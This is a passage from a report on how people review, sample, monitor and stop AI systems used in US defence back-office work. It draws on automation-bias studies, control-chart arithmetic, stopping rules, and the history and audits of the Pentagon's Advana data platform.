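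The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as an emission. Similarly, a clerk with the delivery note could easily spot that 12 pumps had been recorded as 21, but might not know that the supplier counts pumps in pairs.

Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through than workers who only had to click "incorrect", but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers with favourable views of AI missed more errors. More than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so people might catch fewer errors in an office where errors are rare.

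In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a silent error, which the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers warned participants that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is right.

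Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This difference doesn't prove that spending more time improves checking, because fixing an error also takes time.

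In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In only 35 did a targeted check produce evidence that could have exposed the error, and in five of those participants did not recognise it. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Someone reviewing stock software could similarly enter a delivery and an equal return in a test copy and see whether the total changes.

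Professional reviewers also miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the drafts caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as wrong statements.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

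The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts assessed tissue samples and made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake after right advice in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The two experiments used different tasks, so the order in which people saw the advice may not explain the difference. Still, an office can easily have reviewers write down their own answer first.

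Asking the AI to explain itself is a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

### Military judgements made in seconds

Earlier research on national security decisions used a task less like office work. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with some of its features hidden. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated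 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some of the changes were improvements, so these are not error rates.

A clerk who reviews stock records usually has minutes to decide, can open a file or phone the depot, and sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. The clerk's system is also wrong much less than half the time. The percentages therefore don't predict how many errors an office will miss. The finding that people with a little knowledge of AI defer to it most could still apply to offices and is worth testing there.

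*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Training may explain the gap, but the study design can't show that, and the civilians took the test three years earlier.

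Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the number of rounds they counted roughly equals the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A more important limit for back-office work is that the experiment could not test whether people overlook a problem when the software raises no alarm, as the planner did in the fuel pump example.

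### How many records to review

Reviewing a random sample can show whether a system's error rate is acceptable. If 1% of records are wrong, for example, a reviewer who never misses an error needs a sample of 299 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The chance of finding none is 0.99 raised to the power of the sample size, which falls below 5% at 299 records.

Suppose the reviewer catches only 70% of errors. The chance that a given record is wrong and the reviewer notices is then 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.7%. The general formula for the sample size is

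n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - error rate × catch rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.05 is the accepted chance of finding nothing. With these figures, n is about 426.5, so the reviewer needs 427 records. The next table keeps the error rate at 1% and borrows some catch rates from the experiments.

| Catch rate | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 82% (swapped digits, Beck and colleagues) | 364 |
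| 70% | 427 |
| 39% (silent code errors, Dissanayake and colleagues) | 767 |
| 31% (errors that require knowing the rules, Beck and colleagues) | 965 |

A manager who wrongly assumed the reviewer would catch every error and stopped at 299 records would have an 88% chance of finding an error, not 95%. If the review found no errors, the manager could rule out only error rates above about 1.4%.

The formula assumes that the sample is random and small compared with the whole set of records, which wasn't the case in the audit of 400 removed personnel files. A clerk who checks the first 427 records of the month isn't sampling at random and can't detect a fault that began on the 20th.

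### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

Testers can measure reviewers' catch rate by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the review queue. Ordinary work does not reveal the rate, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 78%. If they catch 14 of 20, the estimate is the same but the range is 48% to 85%. A cautious tester would use the bottom of the range. Using 60% from the first case increases the sample in the example from 427 records to 498.

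Results from seeded errors are useful only if those errors resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. Litvak notes that it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

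An office can test its reviewers with errors copied from its own log of corrections, but the log contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. Testers should add the kinds of errors that reviewers probably miss, such as a deleted warning or a misapplied rule, and report a separate catch rate for each kind.

Seeded errors can also help keep reviewers alert. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half when 10% of items were targets, and in many offices errors are much rarer than that. But if testers raise the share of wrong records from 1% to 10% by seeding, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in a normal week. Testers therefore have to measure the catch rate at the frequency of errors reviewers will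 face afterwards, or keep seeding permanently.

The programming experiment suggests that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because the second group had only six people, but it favours planting a few errors through the week over running an annual test. After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed 51% of silent errors in the second round, up from 28%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but prompt feedback is still worth giving because it takes little effort.

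The main danger of seeding errors is that a missed one will enter the real records. Testers can prevent this by putting the error in a copy of the record and keeping the true record where the reviewer's decision can't affect it. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the seeded copies. After the review, the software deletes each copy, whatever the reviewer decided, and sends the true record for separate review. Before releasing a batch, the software checks it against the list and stops the release if any seeded copy remains.

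The copies also have to stay out of retraining data and official totals. A conscientious reviewer may phone a depot about a false stock figure, so someone has to be available to confirm at once that it was a test. Testers should not use records that an urgent repair depends on. Reviewers should know that some records are seeded, but not which ones. If managers punish individuals for misses, staff may warn one another about the tests, which would make the measured catch rate meaningless.

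### Four ways to organise a review

The next table uses invented figures. An office handles 10,000 records a month, of which 100 are wrong. A check takes three minutes and catches 70% of errors. The 2,000 records that a risk score rates most likely to be wrong include 60 of the 100 errors. Redoing a record from scratch takes ten minutes and exposes 90% of errors.

| Design | Hours a month | Errors found | What it misses |
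|---|---|---|---|
| One person reviews everything | 500 | 70 | Errors that look normal, and more of them as the reviewer tires |
| Random sample of 427 records | 21 | 3 | Nearly all errors, because most are outside the sample |
| The 2,000 riskiest records | 100 | 42 | All errors in records that the score rates as safe |
| A second person redoes every record without seeing the AI's answer | 1,667 | 90 | Mistakes that the person and the AI both make, and errors in a source they share |

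Random sampling serves to measure errors rather than remove them. It also takes the fewest review hours of any of these designs that can reveal an unexpected kind of error anywhere in the records. Sampling by risk finds the most errors per hour, but an office that reviews only risky records never learns what is wrong with the others. A sensible plan therefore assigns most review hours to risky records and reserves some for a random sample.

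*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared similar designs in a simulation of US food-assistance payments. The ground truth came from audits of random samples of households, in which state auditors reopened the files and interviewed people again. Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started with simulated error rates of at least 6%, the level at which they must share benefit costs. Reviewing cases by risk score brought 25 of them below 6%, checking problems that an AI had flagged brought 19 below, and combining the two methods brought 26 below. Where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

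Each design missed different errors. A risk score directed reviewers to a case but not to the mistake in it. The AI could not flag income an applicant had never reported, because nothing in the file showed it. In the combined design, reviewers looked only at the flagged problem in a flagged case, so they missed any other errors in it. The cost advantage depends partly on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them but find only 50% of those they had to search for. Nobody has yet measured those rates with an AI tool of this kind.

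A second person who doesn't see the AI's answer can't be misled by it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong computer prompts made people reading medical images miss cancers they had found unaided. Redoing every record this way would cancel most of the labour that AI saves, so independent review suits a small random sample and the records where an error could do the most harm. Even then, a false stock figure will mislead both the person and the AI if they both rely on it.

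Adding reviewers who see the AI's answer helps less than one might expect, because they can all miss the same errors. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and neither has the knowledge needed to catch the other 30%, together they still catch only 70%, compared with 91% if their misses were independent. A majority vote can also do harm. In the study of rare targets, when most people missed a target, the group's combined answer could be worse than that of one person chosen at random. A single objection should therefore be enough to send a record for a closer check.

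Software can withhold its answer when it is uncertain, so that the reviewer has to work the case out. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced harm overall but increased misses. An office that tries it should make sure reviewers don't take a blank to mean nothing is wrong.

### Is "human in the loop" misleading?

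Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, a government technology team, argues in Military Times that it is "a design failure" to give a person nothing to do except approve what a machine proposes. Nobody can concentrate on a job that mostly involves doing nothing, and the person's skills fade. Dickerson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It stopped so often, with such unclear error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Software flaws caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times without knowing it was delivering repeated overdoses.

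Some studies of human review had better results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Expertise isn't enough, though, since the physicians who reviewed patient messages were doing familiar work and still missed most of the errors.

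Even a mediocre reviewer can help. One who catches 39% of errors reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.61%, provided that the reviewer adds no new ones. Suppose a reviewer of the 10,000 invented records corrects 70 of the 100 errors but also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct records. That adds 99 errors, leaving 129 in total. If the reviewer wrongly changes only one correct record in 1,000, about 40 errors remain. People do reject correct figures. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that required specialist knowledge to confirm.

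Dickerson's criticism therefore applies to a reviewer who has only an "approve" button, and less to one who opens the source before changing or accepting anything. An approver can tell which kind of reviewer an office has by asking what share of seeded errors its reviewers catch and what share of correct records they wrongly change. Until the office has both figures, the approver should keep the risk rating calculated without the human check.

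## Monitoring a system in use and deciding when to stop it

A reviewer's catch rate, like any other test result, applies only to the period when it was measured. An office that tests and approves a system in January has no evidence from that test about how the system performs in June.

### Why a passed test expires

Changes in incoming data are one source of drift. If a squadron switches to a new type of aircraft, or a depot starts recording hours in a different unit, the model receives inputs that the testers never tried.

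Suppliers also change the model. Since ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, two people who give the platform the same task may be using different models. Sometimes the whole tool is replaced, and tests of the old one are then of little use in judging the new one. When policy search moved to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI office planned to support the old GAMECHANGER application only until 26 June.

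Once a tool seems reliable, staff may stop keeping the spreadsheets that used to expose its errors. Other systems also begin to use its output. A forecast approved as advice for one planner may feed automatic orders a year later, and each error then does more damage, even if the error rate is the same.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, the US standards agency. They found wide agreement that organisations need to monitor AI after release, because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings. But monitoring methods are immature, and workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance. The study mainly concerns generative AI and collects expert opinion, so it doesn't show which checks work best.

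### Six checks, in order

Britain's JSP 936 makes monitoring a duty, but an office still has to choose its checks. The following six cover different gaps.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log inputs, outputs and model version | A change of model that nobody announced | Wrong outputs, until somebody examines the log | The same day |
| Check incoming data | Missing files, changed formats and impossible values | Plausible mistakes, such as 21 pumps instead of 12 | Minutes to a day |
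| Compare a random sample with ground truth | Any kind of wrong output, if it is common enough | Rare errors, and outcomes nobody can yet observe | Weeks or months |
| Reconcile records with physical counts | False records that mislead both the model and its reviewers | Errors in things nobody can count, such as a promotion ranking | Up to the time between counts |
| Track corrections made downstream | Errors that passed the earlier checks and caused trouble | Errors that nobody notices or that staff quietly work around | Weeks to years |
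| Rerun a fixed test set after every update | Tasks that the new version does worse | Changes in the data or in how staff use the tool | Before release, if the office can delay the update |

Monitoring starts with a log because later checks and corrections depend on it. Each entry needs the exact input and output, the time, the versions of the model and its instructions, and a reference number that stays with the record when other systems copy it. Participants in the NIST workshops said logging is difficult when a system's components run in several places. Logs of personnel files also contain personal data, so the office has to limit who can read them.

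Software can compare each batch of incoming data with recent batches. If a depot normally sends 900 records a day and sends 450, or if the share of blank fields doubles, someone should check the data before the model uses it. The warning has to reach the people who own the source system, since they are the ones who can correct it.

The main obstacle to checking the random sample is getting ground truth. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes it as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. For a part with a six-month delivery time, the office must wait at least six months for ground truth. Until then, it can check only the forecast's inputs and its predictions for the early months.

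Physical counts expose errors that a comparison between databases can't. Waller recommends that military supply staff monitor picking accuracy (whether workers take the right item from the shelf) and location errors the way manufacturers monitor defects. A depot can count a few shelves every day, checking the most important parts more often, instead of closing for an annual count.

Downstream corrections are easiest to collect automatically, with software that saves both the AI's draft and the version staff finally use. The office can then see what staff changed without asking them. The NIST workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. A fall in corrections could mean that the AI's drafts have improved or that staff have stopped checking them.

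The fixed test set should include every serious error the office has found so far, and the supplier shouldn't see the set. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, testers need to run the set several times before they blame an update for a lower score. New cases should go in a second set so that scores on the first remain comparable.

### A control chart for the weekly sample

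A control chart shows whether a bad week is likely to be chance. The figures in this example are invented. An office's system processes 5,000 records a week, and 4% are normally wrong. Each week staff compare a random sample with ground truth and plot the share of errors. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the formula:

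limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of records in the sample. With 400 records, the limit is 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400), or about 6.9%. With 100 records it is about 9.9%.

If the true error rate rises to 6%, the office would expect 24 errors in a sample of 400, but an alarm requires 28. The chance of finding at least 28 in a given week is about 23%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.23, or a little over four weeks. In a sample of 100, the chance of an alarm is only about 8% a week.

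| | 400 records a week | 100 records a week |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed for an alarm | 28 | 10 |
| Average wait after a rise to 6% | About 4 weeks | About 13 weeks |
| Chance of no alarm in the first 8 weeks | 13% | 52% |
| Average time between false alarms at 4% | Almost 6 years | Almost 3 years |

The rise to 6% adds 100 wrong records a week. By the time the alarm goes off, an average of about 440 extra errors have entered the records with the larger sample and about 1,300 with the smaller one. If each check takes three minutes, the larger sample takes 15 more hours a week than the smaller one. That extra time would be well worth it for records of aircraft parts but probably wasted on records of office furniture.

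Larger changes are much easier to detect. If the error rate jumped to 12%, even the sample of 100 would trigger an alarm in the first week about three times in four. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, ordinary charts detect large shifts quickly, but small ones call for methods that combine results over time. One such method, the cumulative sum chart, adds up the differences from the normal rate so that several slightly bad weeks count together. *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, recommends it for gradual drift.

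A simpler improvement is to add a second alarm that goes off when the sample of 100 contains at least eight errors two weeks in a row. This shortens the average wait from 13 weeks to about ten. False alarms become slightly more common, at about one every two years and three months.

The normal error rate has to come from a period when the system was working well. Some offices recalculate the limits from recent data, but if errors have already risen to 6%, the new limit for 400 records will be about 9.6%, and the raised error rate will fall within it. Tired checkers can also hide the rise by missing errors. If they catch only two-thirds of them, a true rate of 6% will appear on the chart as 4%.

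### When the people who maintain the data leave

This monitoring depends on people who understand the data. In 2025 the Pentagon lost many of the people who looked after Advana, a platform that combines records on finance, logistics, readiness and other business. Advana had more than 72,000 users by 2023 and drew on 437 source systems by June 2024. The platform was already under strain, and the AI office that ran it paused development that month to strengthen it.

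Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* describes how cuts affected Advana, the Pentagon's data platform, mostly through officials who spoke anonymously. The AI office lost nearly 60% of its workers, including two top architects. Promised upgrades to the platform slipped repeatedly, and the department put a planned contract to expand it on hold. The existing system did not meet demand and struggled to run advanced analysis. Some data were returning to separate stores, and some officials said that, in isolated cases, staff had gone back to phone calls and emails for information they used to get from the platform.

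Officials also feared that Advana would collapse under its load, that each command would build its own tools without the department's full data, and that simple requests would routinely take days or weeks. The department called claims of dysfunction "unfounded", and a person familiar with the contracts attributed the loss of contractors to normal transitions. Defense One reported no count of wrong records and no bad decision resulting from the cuts.

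The reported return to separate stores is the most relevant to silent failures. If a depot stops sending data, a forecast that relies on the platform may keep using old figures, and its output will look the same as before. An expert who knows that the depot normally reports every Monday would notice the gap, but that knowledge may not be written down anywhere.

The DoW inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) found weaknesses in the controls over connections that bring non-financial data into Advana. The audit ran from July 2024 to November 2025. The AI office had no platform-wide checks that these data were complete and valid, and left such checks to the owners and users of each source. Users of the three source systems that the auditors examined closely had built their own checks, but users of other systems may not have.

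The platform generated a message when a transfer failed, but the source system's owners received it only if they had signed up for notifications, and the AI office had not actively told them how. At least one system's owners were not getting the messages. The office also had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the 387 non-financial systems. These agreements set out who is responsible for what.

Officials told the auditors that staff turnover and shortages contributed to the missing agreements and to weak control over user accounts. The officials had not set up the other controls because they thought the federal standard did not require them for a system as large and complicated as Advana. The auditors did not test whether the data in Advana were correct, so the audit shows how errors could have passed unnoticed but not how many did.

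The department rejected several of the recommendations. It acknowledged that source systems contained inaccurate and incomplete data but refused to add a banner warning users of this, saying that checking the data was beyond Advana's scope. With a banner, a planner who had never heard of the audit would know to check a surprising munitions figure before using it, even though the banner would not correct any records.

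### What became of Advana in 2026

The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a memo from the Defense Department under its newer name, split the Advana programme into three on 9 January. The War Data Platform supplies data to AI and other applications, a second programme supports financial audits, and a third handles the remaining applications. The memo ordered extra staff for the audit work and gave officials 60 days to review every existing application and drop those that did not serve the audit or another critical purpose. Andrew Mapes, a senior AI official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that Advana had become a "victim of its own success".

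Audit results for the platform's financial controls have improved. A senior official confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report* that an audit of Advana's controls for fiscal year 2025 "was adverse". The audit report is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff cuts contributed to the result. The Department of War later announced a clean opinion on the War Data Platform's controls over financial reporting from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. That opinion does not cover the non-financial connections that the inspector general examined, which carry logistics and readiness data.

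In June 2026 Accenture Federal Services won a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate the War Data Platform, which now uses more than 700 data sources. Former officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) objected that the department was repeating a consulting model that had already failed. A Pentagon official replied that the first task order would deliver measurable results within six months.

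The department now depends on the platform even more. *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department uses it to gather data from 70 critical financial systems and reconcile the transactions, because it can't modernise all the underlying systems before its 2028 audit deadline. Until then, fixing serious weaknesses in financial controls will not be the department's main measure of progress. Reconciliation can reveal where systems differ but not a wrong figure that they share, and a system with weak controls can keep producing wrong figures.

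Public information about the platform may also become scarcer. In November 2026 the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) urged it to publish as much as it used to.

An office that relies on a platform like this can protect itself by asking who maintains each data feed and who would replace that person. It should treat losing that person as a change to the system, as it would a new model version.

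### Setting a stopping rule in advance

An alarm is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or corrective action, and one said the plan for what happens after an anomaly was often unclear. It is best to write the plan before the system goes into use, because staff will later depend on the system and a manager facing a deadline can easily find a reason to delay.

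The rule should take account of what will replace the AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that clerks who do the same work by hand get 5% of records wrong. Switching off the AI at an error rate of 4.5% would make the records worse, while at 6% it would make them better. For the office in the control chart example, a rule could read as follows:

- If a weekly sample of 400 exceeds 6.9%, staff hold back new outputs and check another 400 records within two days.
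- If the second sample exceeds 5%, they switch the system off. If it doesn't, they release the outputs and check 800 records a week for the next month.
- If the log shows a model version that has not passed the fixed test set, they switch the system off until it has.
- If an error could have injured somebody, they stop using the system for that type of record at once, whatever the overall rate.
- If they check fewer than 400 records two weeks in a row, they switch the system off, because nobody knows its error rate any more.

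The second sample would confirm a true rise to 6% about three times in four. After a false alarm, it would stop a healthy system about one time in eight. Without a second sample, every false alarm would stop the work. That matters little for one system with a false alarm every six years, but an army with 50 such systems would have a false alarm about every six weeks.

The last item in the list addresses staff cuts. An office short of people can easily drop sample checks, because nothing visible happens when they stop. If the system may be used only while the checks continue, a manager must either find the staff or openly accept losing the tool.

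The people closest to the work need permission to stop the system without waiting for headquarters. Waller argues that logistics staff must have the training and authority to flag suspect data and stop bad processes, particularly when communications fail. Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it, and someone outside the team should first see an explanation of the fault, passing results on a test set and a clean sample from a supervised trial.

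### Keeping a fallback that works

A stopping rule will fail if the office can't do without the system, so it needs a fallback. This might be clerks working by hand, an earlier version of the model, or a simple method such as using last year's demand as the forecast. Going back to an earlier version is quickest, but the supplier may have withdrawn it, and it won't help if the fault is in the data.

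A system can also become unavailable when it is working well. In February 2026, after the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from federal contracts. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move to other models was still under way. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in an opinion piece, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The affected uses were classified work rather than routine office work, but a supply office could lose its model just as suddenly.

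Few offices can keep enough staff to take over all of an AI system's work. If a clerk needs ten minutes per record, the 5,000 weekly records in the invented example would take 833 hours a week, which is the work of about 21 full-time clerks. If only 500 of the records are urgent, two or three clerks could handle those while the rest wait. Before the system stops, the office has to decide which records are urgent and how long the others can wait without causing harm.

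Those clerks also need practice. The office could switch the AI off for one day a month, preferably without much notice, and measure how many records the staff complete and how many they get wrong. This supplies the 5% figure that the stopping rule relies on and shows whether that figure is getting worse as experienced people leave. The exercise can also reveal that a password has expired or that the only copy of a paper form is out of date. If the staff can't keep up with the urgent records during an exercise, the office doesn't have a fallback, even if its plan describes one.

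### Correcting the records a faulty version touched

Switching off a faulty system doesn't correct what it has already written. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?", and they found no settled answer. The method below depends on the log.

Staff first have to establish when the fault began, which is usually well before the alarm. If it began with a model update, the log lists every record that the new version produced. If it began with a bad data feed, staff need to find every output that used the feed, whichever model version produced it. When the start is unknown, it is safest to assume that the fault began just after the last check that would have revealed it.

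They then mark all these records as suspect so nobody relies on them during the repair. Suppose the faulty version ran for four weeks and produced 20,000 records, of which 6%, or 1,200, are wrong. Checking them all at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours. A faster way is to run the earlier version on the same inputs and check only the records on which the two versions disagree.

In this invented case, the old and new versions disagree on 1,200 records. The new version is wrong on 800 of them and the old version on the other 400. Checking the disagreements takes 60 hours and finds two-thirds of the new version's errors. Both versions make the remaining 400 errors, so comparing the versions can't reveal them.

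Next, staff trace each corrected record to every place that received it. In the fuel pump example, correcting the depot's database would not have changed the readiness report or the exercise plan. Recipients need to know the old value, the new value and the dates when they may have relied on the wrong one. Staff should add the correction as a new dated entry, because overwriting the old value would remove the evidence of why somebody made a decision. They also have to remove the wrong records from any data that developers will use to train the next version.

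Some consequences will remain, because mechanics can't refit a scrapped part and a board may already have given a post to another officer. In those cases, the office can only tell the people affected and look for a remedy, such as a new order or a special selection board. It should also tell users about the 400 errors that the comparison could not find, which are about 2% of the 18,800 unchecked records. Staff can estimate that share from a random sample before they remove the suspect mark.

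## Who answers for errors

Finding, correcting and reporting thousands of wrong records is a lot of work, and someone must be responsible for it. Staff usually know whom to call when a server crashes, but a silent error often results from several people's ordinary work, and some of them may have changed jobs before anyone notices it.

### One wrong forecast and six people

In this invented example, a depot uses an AI forecast to order brake pads for units that need 400 sets a month. In February a workshop shortens its request form, and mechanics start leaving the quantity blank when they repeat an earlier request. Storekeepers know what a blank means and issue the usual amount. In March the supplier updates the model. The old version filled a blank with the workshop's usual quantity, but the new one counts it as zero. From April the depot orders 300 sets a month, and its reserve of 500 hides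 the shortfall until September.

| Role | What this person knew | What would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| User (the planner who approves orders) | 300 was an ordinary quantity | Seeing the number of sets issued next to the forecast |
| System owner (the head of supply) | The tool passed its test in January | A monthly comparison of forecasts with issues, and a log of model versions |
| Data owner (the workshop manager) | Storekeepers understood the new form | A list of the systems that read the form |
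| Supplier | The new version did better on other customers' data | Telling the depot how the new version treats blanks |
| Tester | The old version passed on complete records | A test with missing fields, repeated after the update |
| Auditor | The approval file was complete | Tracing a few orders back to the request forms |

None of the six broke a rule. The blanks had caused no harm under the old model, and the error arose only when the new model processed forms that contained them. Nobody was responsible for checking how the new model handled incomplete forms.

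The system owner is the best person to answer for the whole result, because the owner can order a test, switch the tool off and demand information from the other five. Britain's JSP 936 makes staff who use ordinary office tools responsible for checking the output. That is fair for an email, but here it would put the blame on a planner who never saw the forms.

Answering for an error means finding out what happened, correcting the records and telling the people who relied on them. It should not automatically mean punishment, because someone who expects to be punished for every error has a reason not to look for them. The duty should belong to a post, so that it passes to the next head of supply. Whoever holds the post needs to be able to get the supplier's logs and stop an order, because otherwise they can't carry out the duty.

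### The Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which ran Advana, sets common rules for AI in the US Defense Department. The department created the office in 2022 by merging four organisations.

The office's own duties were unclear for its first few years. In a November 2024 evaluation of how the office governs AI, the DoD Inspector General found that a directive setting out its role, due by June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. The office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it produced one overdue plan and said it was issuing further policy. The department has since issued the directive.

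In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer, which had reported directly to him, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said his aims included faster delivery and closer links between research and use. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of one of the organisations merged into the office, said that such a move signals to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters saw the move as a step towards a uniform push for AI across the department.

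GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department oversees "responsible AI", its term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The CDAO provides guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. Having both aims may get the division a better hearing from people who want new tools quickly, but it may also make the division hesitate to report a problem that would delay one.

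The division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The ten included an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026); officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

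The working council that coordinates this effort across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force was building its own oversight arrangements and had trouble finding out how others had done it. The council is meeting again but still lacks the charter that DoD called for in the 2022 plan.

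GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one use of AI each. Seven said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after release, and three did not know whether anyone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified operational risks. An Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms.

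A respondent who does not know about monitoring may have asked the wrong colleague. The ten uses also included target recognition, and the department had reported 378 uses by February 2026, so the answers can't show how often back-office tools go unmonitored. But an approver could ask any office the same question and request the name of the person who does the monitoring.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The department agreed to both new recommendations by email. They were still open in late October, and EconoTimes reported no completion date. Carrying them out would help offices share what they learn but would not establish who answers for the brake pads.

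### Cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered staff cuts at the independent Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons. Its civilian workforce fell from 126 posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staffing later partly recovered, as Defense News reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

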